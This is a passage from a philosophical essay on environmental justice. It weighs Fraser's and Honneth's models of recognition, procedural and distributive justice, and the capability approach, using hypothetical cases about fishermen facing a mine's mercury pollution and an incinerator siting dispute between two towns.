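On the identity model, whether the manual wrongs the fishermen depends on how it affects their view of themselves. If young fishermen have begun to doubt that their grandparents knew anything, the agency has damaged their self-esteem. If they laugh at the agency and think no less of themselves, it is hard to say how it has harmed them. On the status model, they are wronged in either case, because the mine's consultants count as sources of knowledge about the river and the fishermen do not.

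The status model also has difficulty here, since the manual applies to everyone. Under it, the agency would exclude a farmer's observations too, and would accept a study by the fishermen if they published one. Perhaps the fishermen cannot afford a hydrologist, while the mine can. If so, they lack resources, and the agency should pay for a study. To show that the agency also denies them equal respect, they would need further evidence, for example that staff accept a rancher's diary as a historical record but not an elder's account of the same flood.

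A uniform rule can disadvantage some people more than others. Fraser's example is an election in a mostly Christian country that falls on a Jewish holiday. Everyone has the right to vote, but observant Jews cannot participate on a par with others. Requiring published studies could similarly disadvantage a people who keep their knowledge in stories and practice.

The two models also call for different evidence. Honneth thinks people feel misrecognition as an injury, so an investigator should interview the fishermen and study their protests. On Fraser's account, the investigator looks for obstacles that anyone can verify, in this case by reading the manual and the files. The people concerned then debate in public whether the manual keeps anyone from participating as a peer. Van Uffelen recommends combining the methods by collecting experiences of injustice and then discussing them with everyone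 involved.

Fraser admits that a fair public debate about parity already requires parity among the participants. She thinks this circularity is harmless, because taking part in a practice differs from taking part in criticism of it. That may be right, but it helps the fishermen only if the meeting that judges the manual is not run according to it.

A sincere public tribute to the elders that left the manual unchanged might restore the people's self-esteem, but it would not change their status. Honneth would presumably want a new manual too, since praise that changes nothing rarely convinces anyone. For Fraser, the remedy depends on the case. If the agency thinks the fishermen less competent than other adults, it should start treating them like everyone else. If it ignores what is distinctive about their knowledge, it may need different rules for oral evidence.

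The fishermen might instead agree with the agency, because their schools taught them that their grandparents' stories were superstition. Then none of them would feel slighted or complain, and an investigator who relied on people feeling wronged would find no injustice. Van Uffelen describes a similar case, in which a household has grown so used to a cold home that it no longer notices anything unjust.

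This doesn't refute the identity model, because people can have a damaged relation to themselves without knowing it, and Honneth acknowledges that their sense of injustice is not always reliable. But the investigator then needs another way to detect the damage, and she has to tell people who feel fine that they are not. With the status model, she can point to the manual. The fishermen may dispute that the manual subordinates them, but she does not claim to know their minds better than they do. Zurn, who otherwise criticizes the status model, considers this its real strength.

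### Which claims to reject

Fraser wants a test that also rules out some claims. People who claim recognition must show that institutionalised patterns of value unjustly deny them equal respect or an equal chance of esteem. The word "unjustly" matters because some people lose standing for good reasons. Institutions may devalue racist beliefs, even if racists cannot take part as peers in some settings as a result, because a racist identity includes contempt for others and rejects parity itself. Creationists are a subtler case. Scientists who allocate research funds may discount creationist beliefs, since parity in that setting would undermine the practice of science, but a hospital would wrong creationists by giving them worse care.

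The creationist example gives the agency a poor defence for dismissing the report about the side channel. The agency could argue that oral testimony does not meet the standards of hydrology, but anyone can go and see whether fish spawn there, and a scientist who refuses to check a testable report is not protecting science. If the people also say that the river is an ancestor whom the mine would offend, the agency may leave that claim out of its model of water flow. But deciding how much water the mine should get is not purely a scientific matter, and the ancestor may deserve a place in that decision.

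Fraser's test seems to handle this fairly well, but she offers her cases as intuitions that a fuller account would have to organise, and she does not claim to have that account. Zurn doubts that anyone can settle such disputes without relying on some view of the good life, and his examples include sex-segregated schools and environmental duties to future generations. The case of the ancestor is another such dispute, because an official who treats the offence as one more preference to weigh against profits has already taken a side.

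Zurn points out that identity theorists can reject a racist's claim of misrecognition because it conflicts with their ideals of healthy individual development. They need a standard beyond felt injury because, as van Uffelen notes, neo-Nazis could also claim misrecognition if feeling injured were enough to establish it.

### Displaced redistribution and hardened identities

Fraser makes two criticisms of the identity model. The first is displacement, in which struggles over identity crowd out demands for redistribution. If the fishermen spend ten years getting their stories into the manual, a more generous permit for the mine may meanwhile leave them without fish. The second is that identity politics makes group identities rigid. Once the agency recognises "traditional knowledge", somebody has to define the tradition, and members who disagree come under pressure to conform. If the men who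 fish speak for everyone, the official tradition may leave out the women who gather plants along the banks.

Zurn accepts that the charges fit some theorists. Taylor's theory leaves out economic injustice, and he is willing to override some less important individual rights to help a culture survive. Honneth treats unfair distribution as a kind of misrecognition, which Zurn thinks is a mistake. But the identity model doesn't require either fault. A theorist can hold that misrecognition damages identity and add a separate account of economic injustice. She can also avoid treating group identities as fixed, since on Honneth's account people also demand recognition as human beings and as citizens. For example, fishermen can insist on their rights as citizens without saying anything about their authentic traditions.

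He concludes that a critical theory, meaning a social theory that aims at emancipation, does not require the status model. He also thinks that leaving out psychology weakens Fraser's account, because people can suffer from demeaning attitudes inside institutions whose rules are fair. After the agency rewrites its manual, the staff may still roll their eyes whenever an elder speaks. Fraser could count this as misrecognition if it is an entrenched custom, since her definition of institutions includes informal practices. But the more such habits she counts, the less she can rely on evidence as clear as a written manual.

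Young disputed the displacement charge itself. She agreed that some theorists of multiculturalism neglect economic inequality, but thought Fraser exaggerated the problem by setting culture against the economy. She argued that feminist and anti-racist movements mostly seek recognition as a means to economic and political justice. Many people who promote African American identity, for example, expect solidarity to bring services and jobs to their neighbourhoods. The fishermen would fit this description if they wanted a new manual mainly to protect the fish. Young's argument answers the displacement charge well, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks misrecognition is a separate wrong. If the fishermen want recognition only to protect the fish, it can be treated as just another item on the checklist.

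Young also thought Fraser's framework created the conflict between remedies that affirm a group's difference and those that abolish it. Zurn (2004), in *Group Balkanization or Societal Homogenization*, is more sympathetic to the framework. He accepts that groups often have to choose between stressing their differences and dissolving them, but denies that this choice corresponds to the one between recognition and redistribution. If the fishermen claimed a fixed share of the river as a people, for instance, they would be asking for resources in a way that makes the group more distinct. By 2004, Fraser herself no longer endorsed a general dilemma.

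### Recognition granted by a state

Coulthard answers the displacement charge partly as Young does, by arguing that Indigenous peoples' cultural claims always include demands for land, political power and resources. In the 1970s, the movement of his own people, the Dene of northern Canada, combined cultural claims with a demand for radical economic and political change. But he thinks its cultural claims gradually became detached from that demand over the next forty years, and he blames the kind of recognition that Canada offered, not cultural politics as such.

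His main objection applies to both models. Suppose the state gives the fishermen an advisory council, writes their knowledge into the manual and signs a self-government agreement. They now feel respected and sit with the agency's scientists as peers. But the state still decides who counts as a people, which knowledge qualifies and how much water the mine gets. By accepting these terms, the fishermen may have confirmed its authority over a river they never gave up.

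Coulthard takes this argument from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial theorist. Fanon denied that Hegel's story of master and slave fits the colonies, because the colonial master wants the slave's work rather than his recognition. Coulthard argues that in Canada the state mainly wants access to land. The stronger side therefore sets the terms of recognition in its own interest. Over time the colonised may also become attached to the recognition they are given, which helps to keep the arrangement stable.

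According to Coulthard, Canada relied mainly on exclusion and forced assimilation until 1969, when the government proposed to remove the separate legal status of First Nations people. Their resistance made it withdraw the plan. The constitution of 1982 recognised existing Aboriginal and treaty rights, and in 1995 the federal government recognised an inherent right to self-government. He argues that Indigenous peoples still lost land and authority under colonial rule, though by a different method. He wants them to turn from seeking state recognition to taking direct action and reviving their own practices. He calls this a "resurgent politics of recognition", in which they draw their sense of worth from themselves.

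The objection is strongest against forms of recognition that leave control of the land unchanged, and less convincing as a reason to stop seeking legal recognition altogether. In 1973 the Nisga'a people narrowly lost a claim to their territory in the Supreme Court of Canada, yet Coulthard himself reports that the ruling led the government to end its fifty-two-year refusal to recognise such claims. If the fishermen ignored the agency, it would write the mine's permit without them. The continued loss of land does not show that recognition caused the loss, or that Indigenous peoples would have kept more land without recognition.

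Coulthard has nonetheless found a gap in the status model. Parity makes people peers within one society, but the fishermen may want to govern their river as a separate nation. Fraser left movements for national recognition outside the scope of her lectures.

In *The Recognition Dimensions of Environmental Justice in Indian Country* (2011), the philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte is more hopeful than Coulthard about recognition between governments. He argues that theories of environmental justice that include recognition are best suited to judging whether government-to-government relations, tribal institutions and the provision of funds are fair. His position is partly compatible with Coulthard's, since someone could use such a theory to show that a particular agreement is unfair, but Coulthard doubts that the settler state can be a source of liberation at all.

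Whyte sees three challenges for recognition in Indian Country. Tribes' situations differ greatly, people disagree about what counts as traditional, and tribal governments make decisions that conflict with many values of the environmental and environmental justice movements. The third is perhaps the most uncomfortable for outside supporters. If the fishermen's own government approved the mine, an ally who had supported them only as guardians of nature might want to overrule it, although respecting a government surely includes letting it make decisions that its supporters dislike.

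In other work, Whyte defines the injustice in terms closer to Coulthard's. *Indigenous Food Systems, Environmental Justice, and Settler-Industrial States* (2015) describes it as interference with Indigenous peoples' collective capacity to decide for themselves how to adapt to large forces such as climate change and economic transitions. *Indigenous Experience, Environmental Justice and Settler Colonialism* describes it as one society robbing another of its capacities to experience the world as a place of collective life. If Whyte is right, the manual matters less than the permit, because the agency could accept everything the fishermen know about the river and still wrong them by deciding its future in their place.

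## Whether fair distribution already covers procedure and recognition

A defender of distributive justice can agree that the agency wronged the river people without accepting further kinds of justice. She can say that the agency kept too large a share of the power to decide about the river, and that it gave the people a smaller share of respect than it gave the mine's consultants. If she can describe every complaint about procedure or recognition this way, the three dimensions are not separate kinds of justice, though they may still be a good checklist.

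### Meaning, cause and remedy

The claim that one injustice reduces to another can mean that the two complaints have the same content, that one injustice causes the other, or that correcting one corrects the other. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

In *Measuring the right thing*, a chapter on choosing metrics for AI systems, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) use a familiar philosophical example: the creatures that have hearts happen to be the same ones that have kidneys, but hearts and kidneys have different functions. Similarly, even if every town that officials looked down on also had too many polluting plants, contempt and pollution would still be different things. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also warn that anybody can split a concept. A useful division has to follow a real difference, and we would learn nothing by calling justice "a-justice" in procedures whose names begin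 with the letters A to M and "b-justice" in the rest.

An injustice of one kind can also call for a remedy of another kind. Fraser gives the example of gay and lesbian Americans in the 1990s, whom employers could dismiss and whom tax and inheritance law disadvantaged. She traces these economic harms to misrecognition, in the form of norms that stigmatised homosexuality. But she thinks reformers might do well to attack the economic harms first, because they may be easier to challenge than the anxieties behind homophobia, and because people who could lose their jobs by coming out are in a poor position to fight for respect.

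### Equal respect as a premise

One argument for treating recognition as part of distribution is that fair distribution already presupposes it. Primary goods are things people want whatever else they want, and Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important of them. Schlosberg explains that Rawls saw self-respect as both a precondition and a result of his principles of justice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly treated equality of resources as the way a distribution expresses people's equal moral worth.

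The political theorist David Miller, whose view Schlosberg also reports, argues most directly that distributive justice already includes recognition. A theorist who places people behind the veil of ignorance must already regard them as persons who deserve respect. Miller also considers recognition an integral part of fair procedure, so on his view it does not need a separate category.

Schlosberg imagines a distributive theorist who says that if all communities faced the same environmental risk, whatever their race or class, they would no longer demand recognition. He answers that such a distribution will never come about without social respect. That may well be true, but it is a claim about causes, so the distributive theorist can accept it. She will treat respect as a means to fair shares and tell the county to throw away its map for that reason.

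Schlosberg also replies that one cannot consistently hold both that a fair distribution presupposes recognition and that it distributes recognition. This seems to confuse people's worth with how they are treated. A theorist can consistently assume that the residents of Eastfield are worth as much as anyone else, and then ask whether the county gives them the votes and the place on the map that people of equal worth should have. Schlosberg grants that states can distribute some recognition, for example by extending the right to vote.

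However, if worth and treatment are different, Miller cannot infer from people's equal worth that their treatment needs no separate attention. An official who sincerely believes that everyone is equal can keep using a map that leaves Eastfield out. And if people deserve fair shares because they are equals, equal standing explains fair distribution rather than the reverse, which fits poorly with Miller's attempt to reduce recognition to distribution.

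### Respect and power as things to share out

A bolder defender of the distributive view treats respect as one more good to distribute. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, call this the "consumerist view" and trace it to the philosopher Amélie Oksenberg Rorty. On this view, people can possess status, power, dignity and self-respect much as they possess money, and anything valuable can in principle be divided into shares and compared. One practical advantage is that an auditor can ask how many seats each town has on the board and how much information each town had before the vote.

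Schlosberg replies, following Young, that recognition is a relationship and a social norm rather than a thing. He argues that a state cannot hand it out like housing assistance, because much of it depends on how people treat each other outside state institutions. But this may show only that the state is not the sole distributor of recognition. Relationships can also be compared. A right to repayment is a relation between a creditor and a debtor, yet the idea of equal rights makes sense.

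Young's argument against treating power as a stock is a stronger objection to the distributive view. Suppose the county board has seven seats, three for Eastfield and four for Westfield, and the members from each town always vote together. Eastfield holds 43% of the seats but loses every vote on which the towns disagree. A theorist who treats seats as the stock of power would consider this nearly fair. A defender of the distributive view can answer that the theorist should have counted each town's chance of changing a decision, which is zero for Eastfield. That is a good answer, and it allows the defender to keep describing this case in distributive terms.

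Suppose a state official takes over and alone decides for both towns. The towns then have equal shares of power, because neither has any. The defender will say that the official has too much power, but few people think an official should have exactly as much power over siting as each resident. They want her to act under the law, give reasons, and lose her post if she abuses it. To say which inequalities of power are acceptable, the defender needs an account of legitimate authority, which the idea of a share does not supply. The defender can reply that the idea of a share doesn't tell us what a fair wage is either. That is true, but it means the defender is using shares to state the result of an argument about procedure, and still needs that argument.

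It also matters who shows the respect. If Westfield pays for the damage from Eastfield's smoke, Eastfield's residents are as well off as if the county had paid the same sum. But if the county's officials treat them with contempt, admiration from a neighbouring county does not make up for it. Fraser's example of the Black banker who cannot get a taxi is similar. A chauffeur would solve what a distributive theorist might call his lack of transport, but the drivers who pass him by would still treat him as someone to avoid.

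The theorist can say that the banker whom taxi drivers refuse to pick up still lacks a good, namely equal treatment by taxi drivers. Fraser thinks that such "purely verbal subsumptions" achieve nothing, and she seems right. If everything that people are owed counts as a good, then every wrong is an unfair distribution by definition, and we learn nothing about the banker by calling his case one. Her worry that a merged theory hides practical conflicts goes a little too far, because a theorist who lists money and respect as separate goods can notice when one rises and the other falls, as long as she doesn't add them into a single total.

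Fraser leaves open that someone might yet extend distributive theory to cover culture. She singles out the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who treats access to an "intact cultural structure" as a primary good that societies should distribute fairly. Under this theory, the river people could claim a secure fishing culture as part of their fair share. Fraser thinks it suits countries such as Canada, where national groups seek some self-rule, better than places where people with no clearly separate culture want to take part in a common society as equals. It would do little for Eastfield, because its residents live much as people in Westfield do, and a threat to their way of life is not what is wrong with the map.

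### Procedures and their results

Another argument for reducing procedure to distribution starts from the instrumental view that a procedure is good only because it tends to produce good outcomes. This view has some plausibility, because hearings bring out facts that officials don't know, such as where the fish spawn, and officials who must publish their reasons find it harder to favour their friends. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp explain that if the kinds of outcomes a procedure leads to are all we need to know about it, we should measure the outcomes, and a separate idea of procedural justice is superfluous. They suggest that Rawls's theory may lead to this conclusion, but they regard his account as controversial and treat procedural and distributive justice as separate ideas.

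They also describe an employer who fills jobs by lottery. Every applicant has the same chance, and different groups get jobs at the same rate, yet the hiring feels far from fair because it ignores merit. This is weaker evidence against the instrumental view than it looks, because they suggest measuring procedural fairness here by whether the people selected do well in the job, which is an outcome. An instrumentalist can therefore say that the lottery is unfair because it tends to give jobs to the wrong people. To challenge the instrumental view, we would need a procedure that produces outcomes as good as the alternatives do and still seems unfair.

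Her own difficulty is that she needs a standard for good outcomes. Boards that agree on every risk can still disagree about the standard, and under pure procedural justice no independent standard exists. She can insist that one standard is correct even though people dispute it. But the county has to build somewhere before the dispute is settled, and it cannot easily justify its decision to the losing town by citing a standard that the town has good reasons to reject. A fair procedure gives the town some reason to accept the result in the meantime, whether or not the result is correct.

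### The same site, chosen in three ways

One way to test the reduction is to keep the outcome fixed and change how the county reaches it. Suppose that priority to the worst off is the right standard and that the plant goes to Westfield, as that standard requires. The county could get there in several ways:

- *A secret order.* The county executive signs an order and tells nobody. Westfield finds out when the construction lorries arrive.
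- *A mocked objection.* The board publishes its studies and holds hearings before an open vote. Members of a small immigrant church object that smoke will drift over their outdoor services. The chair imitates their accents and other members laugh. The board nonetheless considers the objection, gives good reasons for rejecting it, and counts every vote equally.
- *A respectful vote.* The hearings, the reasons and the vote are the same, and nobody mocks anyone.

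People in Westfield may still hate the plant after the respectful vote. Someone who thinks the towns should share new burdens equally can still complain, but her complaint is about distribution. By the standard we have assumed, Westfield has no complaint in this case, so any complaint it has in the other two cases must come from the secrecy or the mockery.

Most people would say that the secret order wrongs Westfield. The instrumentalist can explain this by saying that secret orders, like drunk driving, are dangerous even when a particular instance turns out well. We therefore have to hold fixed how the procedures tend to turn out, as well as the single outcome. Suppose that for thirty years the executive's secret orders have picked exactly the sites an open board would have picked, and everyone has good reason to expect this to continue.

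The people put at risk still seem to have some complaint, because the executive exposed them to a risk of death without giving them a reason or a chance to object. But the intuition is weaker than before, and some readers will no longer have it. Evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake would not settle the matter.

If the complaint does remain, the defender of distribution can restate most of it by saying that Westfield got too little information and too little influence. She can also explain why money does not settle it, because Rawls gives everyone a claim to equal basic liberties that they cannot lose, and she could treat the right to a hearing in the same way. But she has not yet explained why Westfield was owed a hearing when a town 500 miles away, which also heard nothing, was not. Westfield was owed one because the executive was deciding what risk its people would live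 with. She can build that into her rule for who gets a share, but the rule then depends on the relation between the person who decides and the people who bear the decision.

The mocked objection is harder for the defender to explain in terms of distribution. The churchgoers had the same information and vote as everyone else, and they got a proper answer, but they can still complain that their own government ridiculed them. This complaint does not depend on getting less respect than other speakers. If the chair mocked every speaker in the same way, respect would be equally distributed, but the churchgoers would still have their complaint and the other speakers would have one too. The defender could instead say that everyone should get enough respect. That fits the case, but it no longer involves a comparison between people, and it is hard to see what it adds to the rule that officials should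 not ridicule the public.

Equal mockery is also awkward for Fraser's status model. A chair who insults everybody does not rank one group of residents below another, so no group is subordinated in the model's sense. Even the original insult to the churchgoers might not count as subordination if it happened only once. An identity theorist could more easily condemn both the equal mockery and the single insult.

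Miller could argue that the mockery is a procedural wrong, since a hearing in which the chair mocks people is not a fair hearing. This is hard to refute for a remark made at a hearing. But if the chair behaved well until the vote was over and then printed the same jokes in the county newsletter, the churchgoers would still have a complaint, even though the procedure had been fair and was finished. The test therefore supports recognition as a separate complaint better than it supports procedure, because the argument for procedure depends heavily on an intuition about a secretive official with an unusually good record.

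### Honneth's reduction in the other direction

Honneth argues the reverse, that recognition is the fundamental moral category and includes distribution. Fraser and Honneth debate this in alternating chapters of *Redistribution Or Recognition?* (2003). According to Zurn (2005), Honneth's main work on recognition had seemed closer to identity politics, and he brought material distribution back into his theory partly in response to Fraser's criticism.

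Honneth argues that people's incomes and jobs reflect institutionalised judgements about whose contributions matter. This is persuasive for some work, and Fraser agrees that norms devaluing activities coded as feminine help keep women's wages low. Honneth's account also explains why people in Eastfield might take another incinerator as an insult, since the board's choice seems to show that it cares less about their health.

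But suppose the plant ends up in Eastfield because of an honest error in the emissions model, which the board discovers only after construction. Nobody judged the residents to be worth less, yet they are breathing more smoke. Honneth's defender might call this bad luck that becomes an injustice when the board refuses to correct it, because refusing would show disrespect. That view is possible, but it would mean that the residents' share of the smoke does not itself wrong them.

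Fraser's counterexample is a skilled worker whose factory closes after a speculative merger. Society values his trade and does not look down on people like him. He loses his job because the owners can make more money without the factory. Engelmann and Susser give the similar case of a company that moves production elsewhere, and observe that Honneth has to treat economic structures as able to grant or withhold recognition.

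A defender of Honneth could reasonably reply that the owners can close the factory without asking the workers only because the law allows it, and that such a law arguably reflects a judgement that investors' claims count for more than workers' contributions. In *Unruly Categories*, Young also questions Fraser's distinction between the material processes of the economy and the symbolic processes of culture. The less clear that distinction is, the less the factory looks like a purely economic case.

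The answer explains why the closure is wrong better than it explains why the factory closed or what would help. In a chapter of Hobson's *Recognition Struggles and Social Movements* (2003), Fraser concedes that a cultural explanation of economic inequality might make sense in a society without relatively autonomous markets. There, prestige would determine income directly, so raising a group's standing would raise its income. Where markets exist, income is partly independent of standing, so the machinists would still be out of work even if the town publicly honoured them when the factory shut.

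Honneth's reduction is therefore weakest as a claim about what causes injustice and how to remedy it. It is much harder to refute as a claim about what "injustice" means, but only because no example could disprove it if every unjust law counts as a failure to recognise somebody. The consumerist view is hard to refute for the same reason.

Fraser's alternative, which she calls "perspectival dualism", is to examine every practice in terms of both distribution and recognition. She rejects the idea that distribution belongs to the economy and recognition to culture, because wages also carry a judgement about the worker, and people lose money when they are stigmatised. Her best evidence is that remedies for one kind of injustice can worsen the other. Welfare payments restricted to the poor are the most directly redistributive kind, but they tend to mark recipients as scroungers. In the United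 States, Aid to Families with Dependent Children moved a modest amount of money and brought severe public hostility on the mothers who claimed it. Conversely, laws that recognised women as needing special protection at work kept some of them out of better-paid jobs.

In Eastfield, too, the county may reduce one injustice and add another if it compensates residents for the smoke only if they prove that they are poor. It could avoid this by paying everyone in the town the same amount. Such cases are strong evidence that correcting one injustice does not automatically correct the other, although some deeper principle may still explain both.

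Participatory parity may be such a principle. Engelmann and Susser describe it as equal social standing, which is fairly close to Honneth's view. *Participatory parity and self-realisation* argues that Fraser's standard and Honneth's measure different kinds of thing, so both could belong to a single theory of justice as recognition.

But parity fits environmental risk poorly, because under it, unequal shares are unjust only when they stop people from interacting as peers. An extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death would hardly change how anyone in Eastfield deals with other people, and most residents would never notice it, yet about ten would die. Fraser could rightly reply that death ends participation altogether, but that is equally true of ten deaths in Westfield, so the board cannot use parity to decide which town should bear the risk.

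## Capabilities as a further dimension

A standard based on what people are able to do and be accounts for a small risk of death better than participatory parity does, because a person who dies from the smoke loses every opportunity she had. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered this way of thinking, called the capability approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a partial theory of justice on it. Some environmental justice theorists now list capabilities as a fourth dimension. Others, and sometimes the same ones, use them as a single standard that includes distribution, procedure and recognition.

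### From resources to real opportunities

In his 1979 lectures "Equality of What?", Sen compared two people who have the same resources, one of whom has a disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains that the disabled person is worse off because her wheelchair cannot take her everywhere and she has to pay for it with money the other person can spend as he likes. A theorist who counts only resources would call the two equal. Equalising their happiness would not solve the problem either, because it could mean giving him more money if she is easier to please.

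Sen proposed comparing people's functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something the person has reason to value. A woman who stays at home on election day has the capability to vote if the polling station is round the corner, but not if it is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport, even though she has the same legal right in both cases.

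Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine what a person can do with a resource. A bicycle is of little use to someone who never learned to ride, to a woman in a town where custom forbids women to cycle, or to anyone in a place without decent roads. Schlosberg's *Climate Justice and Capabilities* (2012) makes a similar point about proposals to give everyone an equal carbon emissions allowance, which would meet more of a person's basic needs in a mild climate than in a harsh one.

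Nussbaum went further and listed ten central capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, relations with other species, play, and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that a just society must bring every person up to a threshold level of each, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortfall in another. A government therefore could not justify pollution that damages people's lungs by providing good schools. Sen has declined to set a universal list, and wants people to work out more specific ones through public discussion.

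### Mercury in the river

Suppose the mine upstream of the river people leaks mercury, and the fish now contain 0.1 micrograms of it per gram. One family lives mainly on fish, and each adult eats 150 grams a day, taking in 15 micrograms of mercury. A neighbour who eats fish occasionally averages 15 grams a day and takes in 1.5 micrograms.

Suppose a health agency warns everyone to stop eating fish from a river polluted with mercury. If they all obey, nobody takes in mercury from the river, so exposure is both low and equal. One household eats chicken instead, but the family next door loses its main food, along with the work of catching and drying the fish and teaching the children how to do it. An official who measures only exposure would miss these losses and consider the problem solved.

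The warning is only advice, so the family is still formally free to fish. But it could once live from the river and stay healthy, and now it can do only one or the other. This is why capability theorists insist on looking at combinations of opportunities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent who can hold a job or look after her children properly, but not both.

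Now suppose the mine's owners give every household the same food voucher. The neighbour can drive to the shop in twenty minutes, but the family has no car and the bus comes only on Tuesdays. The family will not eat as well as the neighbour, even though their vouchers are equal.

The mine could instead clean up the river until the fish carry only 0.02 micrograms of mercury per gram. An adult in the family would then take in 3 micrograms a day and the neighbour 0.3. The family's exposure would still be ten times the neighbour's, and both would take in more mercury than under the warning. Someone who judges only by exposure must therefore prefer the warning, whether she cares about the total or about equality. Yet if 3 micrograms a day is safe, the clean-up is clearly better for the family, because they can eat the fish again. Measuring exposure is still useful for finding out who is in danger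 and how clean the river needs to be, but it leaves out what the family loses by giving up the fish.

### Capabilities in environmental justice

Schlosberg (2007), in *Defining Environmental Justice*, argued that a theory of environmental justice should include distribution but must also include recognition, capabilities and participation. Capabilities seem to be one of four dimensions here. According to Edwards, Reid and Hunter, in *Environmental Justice, capabilities, and the theorization of well-being*, the book also presents capabilities as a framework for environmental justice as a whole, replacing Rawls's framework.

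In *Justicia ambiental y climática*, a Spanish summary of his work, Schlosberg (2011) says that both who gets goods and how people turn them into flourishing lives matter. He does not try to establish which notion of justice is the true one, because people in political disputes demand several kinds at once. This is a reasonable way to describe a movement, but it does not explain how capabilities relate to distribution, procedure and recognition.

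He also holds that communities, as well as individuals, suffer injustice. Schlosberg and Carruthers (2010), in *Indigenous Struggles, Environmental Justice, and Community Capabilities*, defend this claim with case studies from the United States and Chile. They argue that indigenous struggles are partly about a community's ability to function and to reproduce its social and cultural life. In the American case, several tribes opposed a ski resort's plan to make snow from treated wastewater on a mountain they hold sacred. Testing the water could show whether the snow would make anyone ill, but not how it would affect the tribes' religious life.

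In *Allocating the earth* (2014), the political theorist Breena Holland builds on Nussbaum's version of the approach and proposes that environmental policy should secure the basic capabilities people need for a flourishing and dignified life. She calls ecological functioning a "meta-capability" because people cannot have any of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list without functioning ecosystems. She would also restrict choices that push other people below a threshold of capability. If the mercury left the family unable to eat safely, the mine's owners could not defend the leak by pointing to the mine's jobs and profits.

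"Meta-capability" is a slightly awkward term, because a stable climate is not something a person can do or be. "Irreplaceable precondition" would be clearer, and would also distinguish the loss of a habitable climate from the loss of something replaceable, such as the fish a family eats, for which it can perhaps find other food. Schlosberg says that Holland concentrates on the environment as a support for human needs, while his own approach gives more attention to recognition, communities and the nonhuman world.

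### A better measure of shares

A defender of distributive justice can accept everything said about the fish and still deny that capabilities add a dimension. The title of Sen's lectures asks what a theory of equality should equalise, and "capabilities" is an answer to that question. On this view, Sen showed that distributive theorists had been measuring shares badly. Losing one's food supply is a burden in the ordinary sense, so the family is complaining that it bears too large a share of the mine's burdens. Holland's book supports this reading, since its subtitle calls her theory a "distributional framework".

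A distributive theory can require that everyone have enough, as Nussbaum's thresholds do, instead of requiring equality. It can then explain why the family's complaint needs no comparison with anybody, which someone could otherwise give as a reason for adding a fourth dimension. If the neighbour also lived on fish, both households would lose their food equally, and both would still have a complaint because neither would have enough.

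After the board agrees to measure capabilities against thresholds, it still has to decide how to weigh deaths and existing burdens, so much of the old argument over siting standards remains. Suppose the threshold for bodily health rules out a lifetime pollution risk above 2.5 in 1,000. The incinerator then has to go to Westfield, because either of the county's other options would push Eastfield over the limit. If the limit is 4 in 1,000, all three options pass, and the threshold gives the board no reason to prefer 10 expected deaths to 12. If it is 1 in 1,000, Eastfield is already over the limit and stays there wherever the county builds.

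The best case for a fourth dimension is one in which both households have the same vouchers and the same exposure, the agency gave both a fair hearing, and nobody looks down on either, yet the family still cannot live as it did. This is a fourth kind of complaint if distributive justice covers only resources and exposure, but a distributive one if it covers every serious burden, as the definition in terms of burdens, risks and benefits suggests. The objection therefore succeeds against treating capabilities as a separate kind of wrong, but less clearly against listing them separately on a checklist. Officials who ask only about shares tend to count what their instruments can measure, and they would have caught the mistake about the fish if they had also had to ask, under a separate heading, what people can no longer do.

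### Whether a people can have capabilities

Suppose forty families among the river people gather each spring to net and dry the first fish together. If thirty-nine of them give up fishing because of the mercury, the last one cannot hold the gathering, even if somebody supplies it with clean fish. Sen's version of the approach deals mainly with individuals, and critics argue that many capabilities require people to act together. Friendship and political assembly are other examples.

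According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks this criticism confuses moral individualism, the view that only individuals ultimately matter, with explanatory individualism, the view that everything in social life can be explained by facts about individuals. She thinks the capability approach is committed only to the moral view. So she can say that each member of the forty families has lost a valuable opportunity, and that this opportunity depended on the other families.

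This reply covers most, but not all, of what defenders of community capabilities want. Suppose the mine pays all forty families so generously that they freely move to the city and live contentedly there. The gatherings stop, and within two generations nobody knows how to dry the fish. If only individuals ultimately matter, it is hard to say whom the mine has wronged, except perhaps grandchildren who would have liked to learn. If the people, as a group, has a claim to continue existing, the mine may have wronged it even though no member complains.

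The stronger claim, that a community matters apart from its members, has a problem: a daughter who wants to leave would then threaten something to which her people has a right. Schlosberg's evidence that movements speak about communities does not settle whether the claim is correct, because an activist who says that her community must survive could mean either that its members need it or that it matters apart from them.

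### Who writes the list

The family's case also depends on how one describes the capability it has lost. A good shop and a reliable bus would restore "being well nourished", leaving the family with no complaint, but they would not restore "feeding oneself from the river". Capability theorists usually prefer general descriptions and leave the details to each person. For example, they ask whether someone is able to travel, not whether she can go to China. Described this generally, the fish seem like one diet among many, and the family's loss seems smaller than it probably is. One could add another general capability, such as keeping up a way of life, but somebody has to decide whether it belongs on the list.

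Theorists disagree about who should decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum wants constitutional guarantees, while Sen relies on public discussion. Later proposals described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* include Robeyns's work on generating lists for social research and Sabina Alkire's participatory approach. For Schlosberg, the political opportunity to determine which capabilities one needs is itself a basic capability.

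Deciding through public participation which capabilities matter seems circular, because people need some capabilities before they can participate. Someone sick with mercury poisoning, for example, will struggle to take part in a public meeting. Holland would first guarantee thresholds for the capabilities that participation requires, and reject policies that destroy the environmental conditions those capabilities depend on. This avoids the circularity by settling some capabilities before the discussion, but it gives whoever chooses them considerable power over everyone else.

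The objection that somebody must decide which capabilities to protect means that a capability theory needs a fair procedure, but not that the theory is only about procedure. Suppose a valley holds a well-run vote on the list of capabilities, and people who rarely eat fish outvote the families who depend on it for food. Those families lose their food even though the vote was fair. Every distributive standard raises the same difficulty, since somebody also has to decide whether a county should minimise deaths or protect the worst off.

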